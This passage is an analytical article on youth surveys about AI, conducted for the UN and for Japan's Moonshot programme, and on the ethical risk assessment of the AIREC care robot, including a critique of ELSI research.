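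The project aimed partly to learn which attitudes young people share across the world and which depend on culture. Hogenhout and Takahashi sensibly give no results by country, though they say that frequent contact with AI was "consistent around the world". The survey therefore adds nothing to Takahashi's contrast between a positive Japan and a negative West. To study cultures, researchers need to survey many more people in fewer countries. The Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, for example, questioned nearly 2,850 teenagers in three countries for *How Teens in the U.S., Brazil, and France Use AI Chatbots*.

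### Newer international surveys

The UN respondents answered about eight months before the release of ChatGPT. Their questionnaire gave Siri, Alexa, drones and self-driving cars as examples. Most respondents had probably never seen a program write a passable poem when 57.7% of them said they preferred that humans create art and culture.

Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab have since published a much larger study. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, written for the news site 404 Media, reports a sample of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. The Russian site SecurityLab gives the exact number as 15,925 and dates the fieldwork from May to August 2026. Both figures amount to about 1,000 people per country, which would give a margin of error of around three points if the samples were random.

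Only about 20% of young people in the United States, Canada and the UK used AI at least once a day, compared with around 35% in Japan and Italy and almost 40% in Brazil. These figures are far below the 80% in the UN survey, even though AI spread enormously between 2022 and 2026. The gap shows how much the results depend on who answers and on whether the question is about seeing AI or using it.

The Japanese figure seems to conflict with the Nippon Foundation's six-country survey, in which more Japanese than American teenagers had never used generative AI. Both results could be right if Japan has more non-users and also more daily users. Japan and Italy were level, so the results don't divide neatly into East and West.

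The UN and Gallup surveys overlap most on friendship. In 2022, 30% of the UN respondents thought a robot or AI could in principle be their best friend, and 19.5% wanted one. Four years later, a third of Gallup's respondents had used AI as a companion. These results are not directly comparable, because the UN figures are about an imagined best friend, often with a robot's body, while Gallup's is about something people had done, possibly once. Gault reports that in most countries the most common rating of the experience was medium, while the share who gave a high rating ranged from 12% in Poland to almost half in Australia. Gallup's respondents who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but the researchers could not tell whether loneliness leads people to AI or the other way round.

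A second newer study is closer in spirit to the UN project. For 5Rights' *Me & AI*, published in July 2026, a group of children's rights organisations and UN offices surveyed 1,128 children aged 10 to 17 in 49 countries. The most common worry was fake information (68%), followed by loss of critical thinking (42%). Only 35% worried about AI replacing jobs, less than half the UN survey's figure for unemployment.

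The 2022 and 2026 results don't show that young people have stopped worrying about work and started worrying about deepfakes, mainly because the two surveys listed different risks. Fake information was not an option in 2022, and weapons were not an option in 2026, so neither survey could have found the other's result. The children surveyed in 2026 were also younger on average than the UN respondents, who were aged up to 24. The 2026 organisers asked what worried the children most, while the UN respondents could tick as many risks as they liked. In June 2026, UNICEF reported that a third of children in 10 countries were concerned about AI scams or misinformation, which gives some independent support for the worry about fake information.

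The two surveys also differ in the limits respondents set on AI because they offered different options. In *Me & AI*, 60% said AI should never be allowed to create fake images or videos of people, and 53% said it should never be designed to manipulate children or make them addicted. The 2022 survey's list included killing and legal rights, but neither of these options.

The survey results on teaching are more consistent than they look. In 2026, 66% of the children said that AI should never replace teachers, while in 2022 only 36.1% of respondents wanted humans to teach without AI. But another 57.7% in 2022 chose "together", and a child who is happy for a teacher to use AI could give both that answer and the 2026 one. Hardly anyone in the UN survey wanted AI to teach alone.

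*Me & AI* has only about 23 children per country, so it can't compare cultures any better than the UN survey can. Having many more volunteers wouldn't fix self-selection. UNICEF's *Responsible AI for Children and Young People* draws on a poll of nearly 54,000 children and young people in 184 countries. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error below half a percentage point, but the margin of error doesn't account for people who never saw the poll or ignored it.

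### What the UN did with the recommendations

The follow-up came later than Takahashi had planned. In her launch post, she wrote that the winning essayists would speak at a UN conference in May 2022. On a separate page of her blog, she described a planned online seminar with six participants from different age groups. The report came out in August instead of spring, and the organisers moved the discussion to November.

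According to the United Nations, young people then met representatives of Google, Nvidia, Honda and other companies in workshops, which led to recommendations for the private sector, governments and the UN itself. The UN's project page does not list these recommendations. They may have been published elsewhere, but the text is hard to find. Without it, outsiders cannot check whether the recommendations led any company to change a product or any UN body to change a policy.

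The UN has become much more active on AI since then. In July 2026 it held the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments, companies and UN agencies launched a coalition for children's rights in the age of AI (UN News, 2026). The 2022 statement had called for broadly this kind of international discussion, but there is no evidence that it helped to bring it about. UN News' *Youth advocates gather in New York to launch new AI standards*, an account of a youth summit that August, mentions several earlier UN efforts to involve young people in decisions about AI. The 2022 survey is not among them, though the list is short, so the omission proves little.

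At that summit Felipe Paullier, the UN's assistant secretary-general for youth affairs, said that organisers should involve young people from the beginning instead of consulting them at the end as a token gesture. By this standard the 2022 project did only moderately well. Participants could write freely in the essays and refine the statement, but there is no sign that any young person helped to write the questions. For *Me & AI*, 13 children and young people suggested themes for the questionnaire, interpreted the answers and developed the recommendations.

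## The international robot survey and the principles drawn from it

More than a year before the UN project, Takahashi (2020) announced in *Project GenZAI* a survey large enough to compare countries, which would ask 10,000 young people in eight countries about AI. She did not say which countries. The project's name combines Gen Z with AI, and *genzai* is Japanese for "now". The Japanese announcement, *プロジェクト Gen ZAI* (2020), gives the age range as 10 to 24. The survey would cover trust in AI, what young people need from it, the design of robots, the future of work, AI literacy, risks and society in 2050. Her partners were at Cambridge, Harvard and Stanford.

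Project GenZAI was part of Moonshot, a Japanese government programme that funds research towards goals that are decades away. One goal is to create robots that learn, act and live alongside people by 2050. The Waseda roboticist Shigeki Sugano ran a five-year project towards this goal, to develop a robot that would stay with one person for life. The project produced AIREC (AI-driven Robot for Embrace and Care), a two-armed humanoid that can scramble eggs, hang up a suit and help a patient turn over in bed. Takahashi led the project's work on ethical, legal and social issues (ELSI).

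Takahashi's team surveyed about 10,000 people in Japan, the United States and the United Kingdom. In the project's final report, *一人に一台一生寄り添うスマートロボット* ("A smart robot for each person, close by for life"), Sugano calls this a preliminary study but doesn't give the respondents' ages or the results.

### The respondents and the questions

In early 2021 the team was still approaching partner universities and had shortlisted six survey companies, according to Sugano's report for fiscal 2020. The next year it interviewed 30 people aged 12 to 24 in Japan, then did the same in the UK and the US, though Sugano's wording leaves it unclear whether that meant another 30 in each country. In his fiscal 2021 report he also mentions questionnaires and says the preliminary study was aimed mainly at Generation Z. Most of the 10,000 were therefore probably young, but people outside the team can't tell how many.

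The interviews helped the team draft a questionnaire in four parts:

- how people see AI robots
- how they use them
- the opportunities and risks, hopes and fears that come with introducing them
- how well people could adapt to a society with AI robots in it

Sugano described this draft as preparation for a worldwide survey the following year, but he reports no such survey later. In fiscal 2022 the team instead analysed the data it already had from the three countries, so the "preliminary" study of 10,000 people was probably the only one.

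Budget cuts may be part of the reason. From fiscal 2022, Sugano reduced Takahashi's budget to what she had spent the year before. He cut it again in 2023, partly to pay for three more robots, and in 2024, to bring in three new research leaders. Sugano, an engineer, also cut his own budget in 2023 and 2024.

No results are public. In the fiscal 2023 report, Sugano said that the survey data had not been shared but that a release was planned, and he repeats this in the final report. According to his fiscal 2022 report, the team also reviewed the reliability of the data, especially the limits of its sampling, but the conclusions of that review are not public either.

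This is a loss because the survey is the only one of Takahashi's AI surveys that could have tested her contrast between a positive Japan and a negative West. If the team split the sample equally, it had about 3,300 respondents per country. With random samples, the margin of error would be 1.7 percentage points for each country and about 2.4 points for the difference between two countries. The survey should therefore have easily detected gaps as large as those in the Nippon Foundation's survey.

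Even if the results were available, the move from eight countries to three would limit what anyone could conclude from them. A survey with Japan as its only Asian country cannot show whether a difference from the West is specific to Japan.

### Draft principles and risk assessment

The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), which manages this part of Moonshot, sets out how the survey was supposed to influence the robot. JST's *Smart Robot that is Close to One Person for a Lifetime* (2025) lists four steps:

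1. Compare needs and acceptance across regions and cultures.
2. Write development principles for smart robots.
3. Build the principles into the robot's design and control through experiments.
4. Develop a toolkit that improves users' understanding of robots.

The team reached the second step in fiscal 2023, when it drafted the principles from a new analysis of the survey and from its ethical and legal research. It had drafted an ethics policy for AIREC the year before. Neither text seems to be public. Without the principles and the survey results, outsiders cannot tell whether the 10,000 respondents influenced any of the principles.

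For the third step, the team carried out an ethical risk assessment of robots in care, convenience stores and housework, looking for physical, psychological, privacy and environmental risks in each. It then worked with the engineers to turn the assessment into checklists, with measures for each level of risk. The final report does not include the toolkit for users, which was the fourth step.

In its legal work, Takahashi's team also compared AI regulation in Europe, the US and Japan, and studied what happens to people's autonomy when a robot helps them decide. According to JST's summary, the team concluded that autonomy depends on a person's relationships and situation, and is not something a person simply has or lacks. In its philosophical work, the team asked whether a machine can be a moral agent and looked for alternatives to modern Western ideas about people and technology.

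### A care task: leading someone by the hand

The completed risk assessments by Takahashi's team are not public, but the project's engineers analysed a task that illustrates the issues such an assessment has to address. In this task, AIREC takes an older person by the hand and leads them through a care home.

The physical risks are the best documented. Etsuko Kobayashi's group at the University of Tokyo compared the task with ISO 13482, the international safety standard for service robots. Sugano reports that the group identified risks from loss of power, falls, skin friction, the frailty of older people, malfunctions and misunderstandings. AIREC is meant to support people by touching them, serve older people and operate medical devices, and the group concluded that existing standards do not properly cover robots that do any of these things.

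Kenta Kuwana's group at Tokyo Denki University found a problem with applying ordinary risk management to AIREC. Engineers normally assume that people will use a machine as intended, estimate the remaining risk beforehand and ask the user to accept it. But a care-home resident may be too weak or confused to use the robot as intended. Kuwana concluded that AIREC would have to assess the risk on the spot and get the person's agreement as it went along. Trials in a care home also showed that the robot could not do some tasks and monitor the person's condition at the same time, so it would need a separate monitoring system.

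Watching people requires sensors, which raises privacy concerns. Kobayashi's group had already put cameras and a laser scanner in a care home's shared space to record how residents and staff moved. A system that watches people to prevent falls also records those who may never have touched the robot. JST's *目標３ ELSI 論点整理* (2025), a paper on ELSI questions across all the robot projects, sets out two views of such data. It could belong to the people it describes, or it could be a common good that researchers share to improve care. JST does not choose between these views and recommends weighing drawbacks and benefits case by case.

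The psychological risks are harder to define. A resident might fear the robot, or trust it so much that they follow it when they should stop. Kuwana's group observed how healthy adults and older people reacted to AIREC, but the yearly reports do not include its observations. It is also unclear from the public summaries whether "environmental" risks are wet floors and crowded corridors or the robot's effect on the natural environment.

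If the resident falls anyway, somebody has to take responsibility. JST expects robots in 2030 to be autonomous only under set conditions, and thinks existing law is adequate as long as a human is in control. It is less sure about 2050, when a robot might choose its own way of reaching a goal. In its paper, JST also warns about exporting care robots to Europe. The EU's AI Act bans AI that infers people's emotions at work and in schools, and JST notes that care by robots may not suit Europe at all if lawmakers there object in principle to emotional exchange between people and machines.

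### AIREC at Expo 2025

Takahashi's team tried out the checklists in public at Expo 2025 in Osaka. For 12 days in August, AIREC helped people put on socks and demonstrated ultrasound scans, and visitors could feel how softly its arms yielded. About 1,400 people came each day. The team applied a checklist to the demonstrations, held interviews about them, and used the answers to expand the checklist's coverage of psychological risks.

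Sugano does not report how many people the team interviewed, who they were or what they said. Expo visitors are also self-selected, and a healthy visitor who lets a robot put on one sock for fun is in a very different position from someone who needs that help every morning.

In the sock demonstration, AIREC talked to the person while it helped, which should reduce fear. It used its sensors to work out which stage of the task it had reached, so that its remarks would fit. The developers had first built this feature for helping people sit up, where it identified the stage correctly 90% of the time, though they tested it on data from only six attempts. The feature may be the project's best example of attention to psychological risk, but it came from Shogo Okada's engineering group at another institute, and Sugano does not connect it with Takahashi's work.

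### Human First Innovation, and advice to students

JST names Human First Innovation as the idea behind the ELSI work. In Takahashi's 2019 slides, it had three parts: human first, cross-disciplinary innovation and smart wisdom. By her December 2025 interview with Waseda Weekly, self-creation had replaced smart wisdom. "Human first" now includes treating AI as a technology for all of humanity, not for the benefit of one country. "Cross-discipline" means drawing on both the humanities and the sciences to design an AI society that allows for differences in culture and values.

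Takahashi tells students they need three skills: checking AI's output, creating new things with it, and contributing the empathy and ethics she thinks it cannot replace. She wants them to treat AI as a partner in their work and keep asking what kind of person they want to be.

She also worries that people may depend on AI too much and hand over their problems and decisions to it. They may get used to instant answers, think less for themselves and lose autonomy. Her third worry is that generative AI reproduces the biases in its training data. But she is not against confiding in chatbots. She has heard of people with depression who gained confidence by practising conversation with AI and then returned to everyday life. These second-hand stories don't show how often this happens or how often it goes wrong.

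Her worry about dependence applies even more strongly to AIREC. Sugano's goals for the project included reassuring people through emotional communication and helping them with meals and getting into a wheelchair. Somebody who relied on one machine for all this would find it much harder to give up than a chatbot. Short demonstrations at an Expo can't reveal that kind of dependence, which would take months or years to develop.

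Takahashi has continued to speak about the project. Waseda University lists two invited talks she gave in early 2026 on "physical AI", meaning AI that perceives and acts in the physical world, usually through a robot. The first was at a robotics conference in January and the second at the Royal Academy of Engineering in February. Both titles mention lessons from the UN and Moonshot projects, but no text or slides of either talk can be found. Since March 2025 she has also chaired a communications ministry study group on the relationship between people and digital technology. It is equally hard to find out what she has argued there or what the group has changed.

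### Does ELSI research just win acceptance?

A serious objection to this whole line of work is that ELSI research complements the state's technology-led plans instead of questioning them. *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* (2023) makes this argument, drawing on government documents and interviews with three experts who helped write official principles. The state's plans centre on the vision of Society 5.0. In 2016 the government asked for ethical guidelines "as and when necessary" in response to advances in research, so the technology came first. Its 2019 AI principles called for an "AI-Ready Society", in which education, industry and social systems change to get the most out of AI.

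In one of the study's examples, the journal of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence ran a 2014 cover showing a robot maid with a broom, and many people called it sexist. The society set up an ethics committee, which published guidelines in 2017. These did not mention sexism, and the society told its members that the guidelines would not be put into practice immediately.

Takahashi's project has some of the same features. Her research task had "social acceptance" in its title, and JST presents the four steps as the way to global acceptance of smart robots. None of the steps allows for the answer that people do not want a robot for a particular job. The last would change the users, not the robot. The order of events also supports the objection:

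| Fiscal year | Survey and ELSI work | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Preparation of the survey | Specification of the first prototype; choice of three care tasks for risk assessment |
| 2021 | Interviews and preliminary survey | Delivery of three prototypes |
| 2022 | Design proposals; draft ethics policy | Shorter prototype with more touch sensors in its hands |
| 2023 | Draft principles; ethical risk assessment | First trials in a care home |
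| 2025 | Checklist and interviews at the Expo | Public demonstrations |

The engineers had decided what the first robot should be able to do, and chosen its first care tasks, before Takahashi's team interviewed anyone. The team also studied mainly young people. That makes some sense for a robot planned for 2050, but people who were 10 to 24 in 2020 will be only 40 to 54 by then. The older people and care workers whom AIREC would affect first were not the survey's main target, though the engineers did visit care homes and talk to people there.

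On the other hand, the ELSI work began in the project's first months, before any product was finished. When the engineers planned their test rooms in fiscal 2020, they considered what people would want and permit as well as what robots could do. A checklist for a specific task is also far more practical than a list of values that nobody has to follow, and one of the 2023 study's main criticisms is that there is no way to put principles into practice. In its 2025 paper, JST accepts that researchers should discuss ethical problems while they develop a technology, not afterwards.

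There is no list of what Takahashi's team changed in AIREC, though such a list would be the best reply to the objection. The closest candidate for a change is the shorter prototype, built in the same year as the team's design proposals, but Sugano does not say that the proposals led to the prototype. As late as 2025, JST wrote that the team's findings on risk were "planned to be incorporated" into the design. In the final report, Sugano says the risk assessment produced insights useful for designing AIREC, but he names no part, movement or function that is different because of it. The clearest documented effect is on the Expo demonstrations, and therefore on how the project presented its robot to the public, which is close to what the critics would expect. The team may have changed more in meetings that left no public record.
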